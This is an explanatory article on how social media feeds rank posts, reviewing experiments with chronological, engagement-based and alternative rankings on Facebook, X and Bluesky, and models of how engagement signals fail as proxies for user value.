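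In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues argued that Meta had changed its ranking during the election period in ways that reduced misinformation. If so, the researchers in the Meta study compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that had less misinformation than usual, and the result might not apply to Facebook at other times. *Science* discussed the problem in an editorial, "Context matters in social media". Michael Wagner, the project's outside observer, had raised a broader concern in 2023, when he described Meta's partnership with the researchers as "independence by permission".

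The objection limits what the null result covers, but it doesn't show that an ordinary ranked feed would have changed people's attitudes. The study on X gives some reason to think that the emergency changes weren't the main explanation, because it also found no effect from turning ranking off, on another platform and in a year without a presidential election. Although the researchers were independent of X, the company could also have changed its ranking during the seven weeks without telling anyone, and they had to rely mostly on participants' reports of which feed they had used.

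All these experiments also leave out how ranking affects the people who write posts. Giving a few thousand users a chronological feed doesn't change the incentives of a political party or news outlet, whose posts still compete in everyone else's ranked feed. The European parties that told Facebook its ranking had made them more negative were describing this effect. If they were right, some of the attacks in a chronological feed were written for the ranked one, and comparing the two feeds understates how much ranking has changed what people read.

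## Experiments that replaced the ranking rule

Switching people between X's two feeds can only show how those two feeds differ. To test other objectives, researchers have built their own rankings and tried them on people's real feeds. Some ran custom feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build them, and others used browser extensions to reorder posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. One of these experiments comes close to testing a feed ranked by likes, but none changed only the weight on comments.

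### An engagement feed built mostly from likes

In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who were active on Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. One feed was chronological and another ranked posts by engagement. The third, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", started from the engagement ranking and gave extreme users less influence.

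Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) says the engagement feed was meant to mirror the kind of ranking that X and Meta use, but the study's supplement describes a much simpler method. The system started with the posts that had drawn the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day and the past week. It converted the text of each post into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar content, and used them to look for popular posts that resembled ones the user had engaged with. The supplement's detailed explanation of this matching mentions only likes, with the system comparing the most-liked posts to posts the user had liked.

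The system also tracked how many likes each participant had given and how many comments they had written over the previous three days. But the supplement lists no separate predictions or weights for likes and comments. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a platform makes a comment worth fifteen likes instead of one. It does suggest that a feed can promote outrage without weighting comments heavily.

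In a pilot in May 2024, the researchers had ranked a week of posts purely by likes. Of the top 250, 4.3% were toxic, compared with 2.9% of all posts, and 0.9% were constructive, compared with 1.4%. The top 250 therefore included about eleven toxic posts, when the overall rate would predict about seven, so the pilot is weak evidence by itself. The toxicity scores, which come from Google's Perspective software, are also rough. One of the supplement's examples of a toxic post is a happy but very profane message about a program's improved interface.

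### Turning down the most active accounts

The diversified extremity feed reordered only political posts. It lowered posts by people who had already posted more than five times in 24 hours and posts that Perspective rated as toxic, and raised posts that Perspective rated as constructive.

In the pilot, the adjustment for toxicity and constructiveness was small. The researchers took the logarithm of a post's likes and multiplied it by a factor between 0.965, for a purely toxic post, and 1.02, for a purely constructive one. The supplement's example posts include an insult aimed at a journalist and an argument for reducing inequality. The insult would need about 1,380 likes to rank level with the argument if the argument had 1,000. The supplement doesn't give the weights for the live experiment.

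The feed both penalized frequent posters and scored posts for toxicity, so the experiment can't show which change produced its results. Brady told Kellogg Insight, in *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, that the feed involved no "top-down decision about content itself" and only evened out how much each user was heard. That describes the penalty but not the toxicity scoring, which is a decision about content.

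### More outrage in the feed

The engagement feed showed more political, toxic, moralizing and emotional posts than the chronological feed. The biggest increases were in political content and moral outrage, at roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The chronological feed closely matched what people were posting across Bluesky, so the engagement feed was amplifying outrage beyond its share of posts.

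The diversified extremity feed showed less toxic, moralizing, negative and political content than the engagement feed. A referee who reviewed the plan for *Nature* wrote that this "sounds almost like a manipulation check", since the researchers had designed the feed to reduce toxicity. The comparison between the engagement and chronological feeds is more informative because neither used a toxicity score.

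The diversified extremity feed showed slightly less constructive content than the engagement feed, even though it ranked constructive posts higher. Brady and colleagues found two likely reasons. About 10% of the posts labelled constructive also expressed moral outrage, for example by proposing a policy while condemning a perceived wrong, and the engagement feed promoted these. Frequent posters also wrote more constructive and more toxic posts on average, so showing fewer of their posts removed some of both.

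### Perceptions, feelings and behaviour

Every week, participants guessed how socially appropriate other Bluesky users thought it was to post toxic political content. The researchers compared these guesses with participants' own stated views. The engagement feed made the guesses less accurate, and Northwestern University reports that people underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. The guesses were more accurate with the diversified extremity feed.

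Participants also estimated how common various kinds of posts were. The engagement feed made their estimates of emotional, moral and group-related content less accurate before the election but not after it. The diversified extremity feed was no better, perhaps because it changed too little for people to notice. The difference between participants for whom it removed a lot of this content and those for whom it removed relatively little was only about 2.5 percentage points.

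People with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, particularly after the election. The evidence on their own hostility is weaker. A referee summarized the finished manuscript as finding that chronological feeds also reduced users' own animosity, but the researchers had classed this outcome as exploratory. Before the study began, the same referee had worried that about 530 people per feed would be too few to detect an effect.

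In the weeks after Donald Trump won the election, people with the diversified extremity feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. This is evidence against the assumption that users will miss toxic posts, at least in that period and on a platform with mostly left-leaning users.

Participants didn't significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. But they engaged with hostile or moralizing posts so rarely that the researchers could rule out only very large changes in that engagement, roughly a fall of 50% to 70% or a rise of 100% to 175%.

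The number of logins per week didn't differ either, but the study required people to log in twice a day and engage at least three times a week, so this result is weak evidence about whether users would return voluntarily.

The researchers excluded 359 people who missed too many surveys and 166 who used the platform too little, after relaxing their original threshold with the editor's approval. Somewhat more people left the chronological group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the results held under other thresholds. A referee also questioned the decision not to correct for the large number of main tests. Without that correction, isolated findings are less certain than the broad increase in outrage.

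### Five rankings on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of objectives. They held a competition for ranking designs, chose three entries and added two of their own. Participants installed a browser extension that took the top 30 to 50 items from their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds and rearranged, removed or added posts before the page appeared. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025.

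The sample was 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week and completed at least one survey. Each person had the same ranking on all three platforms. The control group of 2,729 people kept the platforms' own order.

| Ranking | People | What it did | Change in polarization index (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | 1,312 | Raised posts and comments that software rated high on qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
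| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | 1,400 | Did the same, and lowered insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | 1,391 | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals took typically conservative positions, or the reverse | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | 1,433 | Replaced political and social posts with ones a language model thought both average Republicans and average Democrats would value | Not significant |
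| Add News | 1,444 | Inserted news on topics matched to the user, from 95 credible outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

The group sizes in the paper add up to 9,709, slightly more than the stated total, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Predicted engagement still strongly influenced these feeds because the extension worked with posts that each platform had already selected. The first two rankings could only reorder those posts. Their results show the effect of adding a second objective to an engagement ranking, which would be the easiest change for a platform to make.

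### A small fall in polarization

The index of affective polarization combined how warmly people felt towards each party, on a scale from 0 to 100, with how comfortable they would be having friends from the other party. Across all five rankings, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05). The gap in warmth between people's own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points, as people felt a little warmer towards the other side and a little cooler towards their own.

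Stray and colleagues note that this gap has grown in the United States by about 0.6 points a year, so the change equals around two and a half years of growth. The change is small compared with the average of 5.4 points found in a review of experiments designed to reduce polarization. However, most of those experiments were one-off exercises whose effects may fade, while a platform can leave a ranking in place indefinitely.

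The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance, and only polarization, reported experience and time spent changed significantly. They found no effect on empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence or well-being. Add News didn't improve people's knowledge of the news, which was its main purpose. Trust in other people, a secondary measure, rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

One result just under the usual significance threshold, among ten outcomes, would not be very convincing by itself. The estimates for all five rankings pointed in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than five independent comparisons would be, because all five used the same control group. If that group had become unusually polarized by chance, every ranking would have looked better by comparison.

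Two other experiments found similar results, which makes the finding more believable. In Ro'ee Levy's experiment, subscribing to news outlets from the other political side reduced the gap by 0.96 points. In another, ranking hostile posts lower on X reduced it by 2.1 points.

### The effect on time spent

The results only partly support the claim in the paper's subtitle that polarization can be reduced "without Sacrificing Engagement". People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The exception was Diverse Approval, which made no significant difference on Facebook or Reddit and reduced time on X.

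If a platform's ranking already produced as much viewing time as possible, any change to it would lower that time. Most of the replacement rankings increased viewing time on X, so X's own ranking was apparently not at that limit. X may not have been trying to maximize time spent, since Narayanan found no sign in 2023 that Twitter's formula predicted how long people would look at a tweet, though the formula could have changed by the end of 2024. An increase of a few seconds a day also doesn't show that more people would still use X a year later.

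People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on a four-question index. Most of the decline came from the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings, which lowered the index by 0.068 and 0.064. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting and that these rankings may have replaced posts people valued. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranking had no significant effect on experience.

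On these results, the ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones looks like the best of the five. It reduced polarization without a detectable loss in experience, and the diversified extremity feed similarly did well on enjoyment. But the combined ranking's effect on polarization was not statistically distinguishable from that of Uprank Bridging alone, so the experiment doesn't show that demoting toxic posts contributed to the reduction.

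Even a small drop in the time people spend on a platform could deter a company from changing its ranking. The cognitive scientist Jason Burton and his colleagues think regulation may be necessary for this reason, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*. In a separate experiment, they found that alternative rankings can lead people to more accurate and less polarized beliefs.

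### Moving hostile posts on X

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues ran the experiment that reduced the gap by 2.1 points and published it in *Science* in 2025. It changed much less than the other studies did. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, the researchers gave a browser extension to 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in the weeks after Joe Biden's withdrawal from the race and the attempt to assassinate Trump.

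TechRepublic's *New Algorithmic Tool Shows Social Media Polarization Isn’t Inevitable* describes an experiment that used a language model to find posts that called for political violence, attacked democratic norms or expressed extreme hostility to the other party. An extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and up for others, without deleting any.

The 2.1-point reduction came after ten days of seeing these posts lower in the feed. In a summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Beckwith calls the results direct causal evidence that how posts are ranked affects how people feel about the opposing party.

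The effect Piccardi measured after ten days seems to conflict with the seven-week experiment on X, in which neither feed changed affective polarization. But a chronological feed still contains many attacks on opponents, so switching to it reduces them only slightly. Piccardi's extension picked out the most hostile posts and may have changed people's exposure to them much more. Its effect might also have faded by the seventh week.

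The extension in effect added a negative weight for a post's content to X's ranking formula, which mostly weights what a viewer is likely to do. A post full of hatred for the other party could therefore drop from the top even if the viewer was very likely to like it, which changing the relative weights of likes and comments would not achieve.

### Feeds ranked by the user's own values

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let users decide which qualities their feeds should promote, whereas researchers made that choice in the studies above. A language model labelled the posts in people's X feeds for the same 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues had used, such as caring, achievement and tradition. The system then scored each post by combining these labels with weights for how much more or less of each value the user wanted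 to see.

In the first experiment, with 141 participants, the weights came from a questionnaire about people's values. In the second, 250 participants set the weights themselves with on-screen controls and watched their feed change. They then saw their posts in the new order and in X's order, without labels, and had to say which was which.

People could tell the two feeds apart, but less easily when they had adjusted several values at once. Someone who asks for more caring and more achievement gets a mixture that is harder to recognize than a feed that emphasizes only one of them.

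Ranking posts by the weights people chose produced an order nearly unrelated to X's. Across 188 feeds, the average Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was 0.06. The two rankings agreed on which of two posts should come first about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a random order.

Recognizing a feed is also much easier than using it every day. Someone may want more posts about caring in principle but find a feed full of them dull after a week. These feeds, like the ones Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences, need a longer test to show whether people would keep using them.

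### What a browser extension can't change

A browser extension lets researchers change a feed without the company's permission, and random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair. But the extension changes only part of what participants see, because people mostly use social media on their phones, where these extensions don't work. Martin Saveski, one of the researchers behind the X experiment, told *Scientific American* that a version for apps would be "technically more difficult" but that the team was exploring it.

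Participants who also used the platforms on their phones therefore kept seeing the ordinary rankings there, which probably made the effects on their attitudes smaller. Phone use also makes the time-spent figures harder to interpret. Stray and colleagues could record only browser activity, so some of the extra 19 seconds on X may have been time people would otherwise have spent on the app.

The people who take part are also unusual. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a little over half entered the sample, and only 3,739 people answered the last survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that people dropped out of some groups at higher rates than others, so the comparison between groups is probably sound. But 62% of the sample leaned Democratic, and people willing to let researchers alter their feeds for months may react differently from those who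 aren't.

Even if a participant sees fewer attacks and becomes less hostile, the people they follow still have the old ranking and keep sharing the same kinds of posts. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that less polarized users like and share less polarizing content. If everyone had the new ranking, these changes could reinforce one another and make the overall effect larger.

The biggest limitation of these studies, which the experiments on chronological feeds share, is that authors still had every reason to write for the existing rankings. This was also true of the Bluesky study, whose 2,000 participants were a small fraction of the network's more than five million registered users.

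Stray and colleagues expect people to write more constructive posts if the major platforms reward them, which would also make the effect larger. European parties told Facebook that they had become more negative to suit its ranking, which gives this some support because a different ranking could encourage the opposite. Researchers have both observed and modelled such shifts.

But authors would adapt to what the software rates as constructive, which may not always be constructive. On Bluesky, about a tenth of constructive posts already expressed moral outrage, though nothing rewarded authors for combining the two. If Facebook began to promote reasoning and personal stories, a party could attack its opponents with a well-argued personal story. The average post might still improve, but the extension experiments can't show by how much, or whether the benefit would shrink as authors adapted.

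To measure how a ranking change affects what people post, a platform would have to change the ranking for nearly everyone in one country or language and keep it the same in a similar one. Facebook began its tests of reduced political content in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, but included only a small percentage of people in each, so a Canadian political party would have had little reason to write its posts differently.

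## Why engagement is a proxy, and how the proxy fails

Facebook, X and YouTube use points, weights and minutes, respectively, as stand-ins for value, which they can't measure directly. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes engagement signals as reactions that people think correlate with value to the user, the platform or others. These signals indicate value, but none of them matches it in every case.

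A post's value to a user might be how glad they would be, looking back, to have seen it, and the signal used to rank it might be the chance that they comment on it. Ranking by the signal can fail even if signal and value rise and fall together on most posts. People mostly see the posts with the highest signal, and those may be the few that have a high signal but low value.

### A good signal and a bad top post

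Suppose 99% of posts are ordinary. Their value, V, ranges evenly from 0 to 10, and their chance of a comment, S, rises in proportion from 0% to 1%. The other 1% are provocations, each with a value of 2 and a 2% chance of a comment. Across all posts, V and S have a correlation of about 0.83, so S looks like an excellent signal.

Now let the system pick the post with the highest S from a random set of candidates:

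| Candidates | Chance that a provocation comes first | Average value of the top post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 8.4 |
| 100 | 63% | 4.9 |
| 500 | 99% | 2.1 |

With ten candidates, ranking by comments works well, because usually none of them is a provocation and the most commented-on ordinary post is a good one. With 100, the top post is slightly worse on average than one picked at random. With 500, which is roughly how many posts reach the main ranking stage of a real feed, the top post is almost always a provocation. A better prediction model wouldn't help, because S already predicts exactly who will comment.

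Other kinds of error do less damage. If V and S follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve) with correlation r, then a post k standard deviations above average on S will be, on average, r × k standard deviations above average on V. The top post out of 500 is typically about 3 standard deviations above average on S. With r = 0.5, it would be about 1.5 above average on V. That is well short of the best post available, but choosing from more posts still helps.

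### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, discussing British monetary policy in 1975, wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it to control something. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. Harm is more likely if the gap has a long tail, meaning that very large mismatches are rare but not rare enough to ignore. The provocations in the example roughly illustrate such a tail.

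Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide these failures into four types, which often occur together.

Regressional failure happens because selecting for a high signal also selects for error. One platform's predictions of survey answers correlated at about 0.2 with the actual answers. If both were normally distributed, the post with the highest prediction out of 500 would be only about 0.6 standard deviations above average in the actual answers. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this, though the loss is smaller with a more accurate one.

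Extremal failure happens when the signal is so high that its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. Some Facebook posts scored a billion points when the average was a few hundred, and nobody had reason to think they were millions of times more meaningful. The invented provocations are another example, since comments track value only up to a 1% chance of a comment.

Causal failure happens when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Instagram's terms for sharing posts outside the app raised such shares by 59% but visits by only 0.09%. People who share a lot may well be loyal users, but getting people to share more barely increased their visits.

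Adversarial failure happens when people exploit the proxy for their own aims, as those who wrote engagement bait on Threads did. One variant is the "cobra effect", named after a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Similarly, a platform that ranks posts by comments in effect rewards arguments.

The types need different remedies. More accurate predictions reduce regressional error, and a cap on scores limits extremal failure, but neither stops an author from baiting people into replying.

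### Longer sessions that are worth less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform could go wrong even if it had no profit motive and only wanted to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that guests have emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when some of them may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

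The researchers model each user as two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The reflective self looks ahead, and the researchers count its preferences as what the person really wants. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
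- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which the researchers call its "moreishness".

The reflective self stays interested for an average of 1 / (1 − q) items. After that, the user gets nothing from the feed but can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self, which takes another p / (1 − p) items on average. This gives:

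session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

If the second quantity would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and the user doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose that W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, and that the platform tries more and more moreish content:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
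| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness (how much the content makes people want more) changes, the longest session is always worth nothing to the user. The platform's engagement figures rise steadily until the user suddenly quits, which the researchers compare to people deleting accounts they had used heavily.

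The platform can't see the last column. If it had instead found content that kept the reflective self interested for longer, with q = 14/15 and p = 0, sessions would also have grown from 10 items to 15, but their value would have risen from 5 to 7.5. An A/B test that measured only session length would give the same result in both cases.

Moreish content isn't always bad for users, because content that grips people may also be better. Suppose v rises with moreishness, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. The user is then best off at p = 0.5, with sessions of 11 items worth 6. Maximizing engagement gives sessions of about 18.6 items, which are again worth nothing. Engagement and value rise together up to a point, but a platform that measures only engagement can't tell when it has passed that point.

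The model describes how long people stay, so it applies most directly to watch time. YouTube's "valued watchtime" can be read as an attempt to exclude the part of a session that users regret on reflection. The model is harder to apply to comments. A furious one-line reply may be impulsive, but a long comment takes enough effort that it is less obviously so.

### One signal to trust

If a platform can't tell value from habit by session length, it might combine several signals. But it still has to know how each signal relates to value, which it can't observe. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) borrows an approach from psychology and political science, where researchers infer hidden traits such as intelligence or ideology from things they can observe.

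In their model, value is a hidden variable that influences what people do. The platform has to assume how one observed action, which they call the anchor variable, relates to value. It can then use the anchor to work out what it can infer about value from the other actions.

Suppose, for example, that people click "not interested" only on posts they don't value, and do so on 2% of those posts. If they click it on 0.8% of the posts they comment on, then 0.8 / 2, or 40%, of the posts they comment on have no value to them. If they click it on 0.1% of the posts they like, then 5% of the posts they like have no value to them. Without asking users, the platform has a reason to treat a like as better evidence of value than a comment.

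The result depends on how well the assumption about the anchor holds. If people who comment angrily on a post are also quicker to click "not interested", the 40% is too high. Still, Facebook's test of predicted dislikes relied on the same kind of button, and survey answers improved in that test, which is some evidence that the button is informative.

### Authors who write for the ranking

These models take the supply of posts as given. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) instead models a game in which creators compete for engagement and decide how much to invest in quality and how much in tricks such as clickbait. The researchers look for an equilibrium, where no creator could do better by changing strategy alone.

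At equilibrium, posts with more tricks also tend to have higher quality, and the researchers found the same pattern in a Twitter dataset. A plausible reason is that people put up with a misleading headline only if the content underneath is worth reading, so creators who use tricks have to compensate with quality. This would also explain the odd result that the average quality of what people consume can fall when tricks become harder to use, since creators who use fewer tricks have less to compensate for.

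This may not contradict the platforms' own finding that their most engaging posts are often of low quality, because their quality scores often penalize clickbait directly. A good article with a misleading headline could get a low score from Facebook and still count as high quality in the model.

Immorlica and colleagues also show that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations. It can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality would, once creators have adjusted. These results depend on the model's assumptions and don't show that any existing feed is worse than a random one.

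### Readers who like what they agree with

A feed can also become more extreme without any change in what authors write. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025), a working paper from Pompeu Fabra University, studies a fixed set of news items about a question with a true answer, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Most items are fairly close to the truth, and so are most people's opinions.

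People in the model see which side an item is on before they click. Most prefer items on their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top. After reading an item, they may "highlight" it (like, share or otherwise endorse it), but only if it is close to their own opinion. People with more extreme opinions are more likely to highlight. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a highlight adds a further amount, η (eta), that the platform chooses.

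The main result is that a higher η increases engagement, misinformation and polarization together. Misinformation here means the average distance between the truth and what people read, and polarization means the distance between what the two sides read. When η was raised from 0 to 100 in simulations, misinformation rose from 2.4 to 3.6 on the model's opinion scale, and polarization rose from 1.8 to 2.8. Extreme readers highlight extreme items, which moves those items up the ranking, and moderate readers click on them because they are near the top.

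The result depends on who highlights items. If people with moderate opinions are as likely to do so as people with extreme ones, a higher η still increases engagement but reduces misinformation and polarization, because most people hold opinions near the truth and push matching items up the ranking. Germano and colleagues think this case fits sport and entertainment. They cite data on more than 10 million American Facebook users, in which people at the two ends of the political spectrum did most of the sharing of political news but not of lighter news. On this account, a platform could keep its weights for holiday photos and lower them for politics, much as Facebook did when it removed comment and share predictions from political posts.

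The model's highlights are endorsements, as likes are, so even a feed that gave heavy weight only to likes could polarize what people read if partisans used the like button most. The model has no action for objecting to a post, so it doesn't cover the confrontational replies on X.

Germano and colleagues propose taxing platforms for each highlight, which would give them a reason to choose a lower η. The proposal assumes that platforms want as many clicks and highlights as possible. If they mainly want people to come back, as their staff say, they may already have some reason to keep η low, in which case the tax would have to be smaller.

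### Survey evidence on the 2018 change

The same researchers looked for the predicted effect in surveys taken around the 2018 launch of Facebook's meaningful social interactions metric. In Italy, they compared people who relied on the internet to form political opinions with people who didn't. After the change, relative to the others, the internet group became 4.6 percentage points more likely to place themselves outside the political centre, from an overall level of 36%, and their affective polarization rose by about 0.12 standard deviations.

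In the United States, the researchers compared Facebook users with people who used other social media. Before the change, 19% overall called themselves very liberal or very conservative. After it, that share rose by about 7 points among Facebook users relative to the others.

Cunningham and colleagues report that even big ranking changes typically move broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Germano and colleagues suggest that experiments on a small fraction of users miss what happens when everyone's feed changes at once, which is a reasonable explanation for the small measured effects.

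But people chose whether to use Facebook, and other events could have affected the groups differently. The Italian survey had no question about Facebook, and Italy held a general election in March 2018. The result holds when the researchers leave out January to March, but this doesn't remove any lasting effects of the election. The American surveys with questions about social media were too irregular to show clearly whether the two groups had been moving in parallel beforehand. The surveys are a reason to take a possible effect on attitudes seriously, but they don't establish its size, and Facebook changed too much at once to attribute it to any one signal.

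### Judging people by what they do

Defenders of engagement ranking can reply that these models are circular because they assume that the user's impulses don't count. Someone who says they want documentaries but watches gossip may simply enjoy gossip. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour revealed preferences, and those people report stated preferences. Watching a video takes time, whereas answering a survey takes almost no effort, and people may give the answer that sounds best. Companies also have behaviour records for all their users but survey answers from very few.

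The defence also has experimental support, because people with engagement-ranked feeds use the apps more and keep coming back. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed for three months in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Jonathan Stray told Hendrix that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting some value from it, and that engagement ranking often makes a better product.

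In that experiment, the share of material from untrustworthy sources was 70% higher in the chronological feed than in the ranked feed on Facebook, and 20% higher on Instagram. This is better evidence for ranking feeds than for ranking them by engagement, since, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, the ranked feeds also included measures of quality.

Coming back to an app shows that a person prefers it to the alternatives at that moment, but not that it gives them as much as it could. In the worked example of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user keeps returning for sessions worth 1, although content that tempted them less to keep going would have made those sessions worth 5. The researchers also cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and some were happier.

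Companies have seen people's behaviour conflict with their later judgement. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Both the engagement and the later opinion come from the same person, and the data don't show which is the real preference, so the company has to choose which one to treat as real.

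Behaviour also depends on how a company sets up the choice. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the option on, but 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. The share of people who seem to want like counts hidden therefore depends on the default.

A company that trusts only behaviour still has to decide which behaviour to count. A person can click on a video, abandon it after ten seconds, leave an angry comment and still open the app the next morning. When YouTube moved from clicks to watch time, it replaced one revealed preference with another. Likes and comments are both actions, so a company can't use the principle that actions are better evidence than words to decide how many likes a comment is worth.

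Retention might settle that question, but Facebook's two-year test of a feed without several quality terms suggests that a mixed formula retains users better than pure engagement does. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade someone to accept worse figures now for a benefit that takes two years to appear. A company could therefore want to keep its users and still put too much weight on engagement.

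### Young adults and the news

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) surveyed and interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who used social media for news, and asked them to explain the difference between what they said they wanted and what they did. They said they wanted high-quality information, but they often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, considered unreliable.

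Participants said they cared about quality and blamed the algorithms for prioritizing engagement. That explanation, the one that reflects best on the participants, may account for why they see so many poor posts, but it doesn't explain why they engage with them.

The researchers then asked participants to build a news feed for an imaginary person, hoping to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers. The resulting feeds drew on more reliable sources than a feed designed to maximize engagement, and participants considered them more satisfying. Participants balanced trustworthiness and diversity against what the imaginary person would find relevant and entertaining, so their ideal feed still took engagement into account.

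The study can't show how common the gap is. Kim and colleagues deliberately excluded people without one. This removed only four people, but the sample was small and came from an online panel. People may also be more high-minded when choosing for someone else than for themselves, and nobody had to use the feeds afterwards. The interviews are better evidence that people can recognize and reason about the conflict than that they would be happier if a platform followed their stated preferences.

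### What platform practitioners recommend

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that platforms should keep ranking by engagement but add more non-engagement signals. They think the most promising near-term steps are surveys about individual posts and better measures of quality. Five of the seven platforms at their workshop were already using such surveys.

Their summary says that these signals can increase retention further, though the public evidence for this is mainly about quality measures, not surveys.

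The preferences people state in surveys can partly reflect the company's own views, because the company chooses the questions. Participants at the workshop had often found that people answered quite differently when asked whether a post angered them than when asked whether it would anger others. A company can try different wordings until it finds a harmless-sounding question that justifies demoting posts it already wanted to demote. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

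Another approach keeps likes and comments but looks at who gives them. A 2020 internal study at Facebook found that comments that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher in quality than those that appealed to one side. X uses a similar principle for Community Notes, which are short corrections written by users, and favours those rated helpful by people who usually disagree. With this approach, a hundred likes split between both parties would count for more than a hundred from one party, which changing the weight on likes alone can't achieve. It is less certain whether this changes how people feel, since the Diverse Approval feed in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had no significant effect on polarization.

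On most platforms, only a few percent of people use any controls beyond following accounts, which limits how much letting users adjust their own feeds can resolve the conflict between stated and revealed preferences. The low figures partly reflect design, since one platform increased use of its controls up to tenfold by making them more prominent. The controls people do use can be informative, and some platforms found that sparse negative feedback predicted quality or survey answers as well as likes and comments did.

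The practitioners found it much easier to change particular experiences than general attitudes. One platform's advice was that "a narrow scope works": reducing unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers is possible, but improving people's overall well-being is hard. Averages can also hide larger effects on a few people, since an average change of 1% might be a 10% change for a tenth of users. Diet videos are harmless to most viewers but may harm someone with an eating disorder, who might also be especially likely to keep watching. YouTube researchers have described a ranking change that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who saw the most of it, rather than the average across all users.
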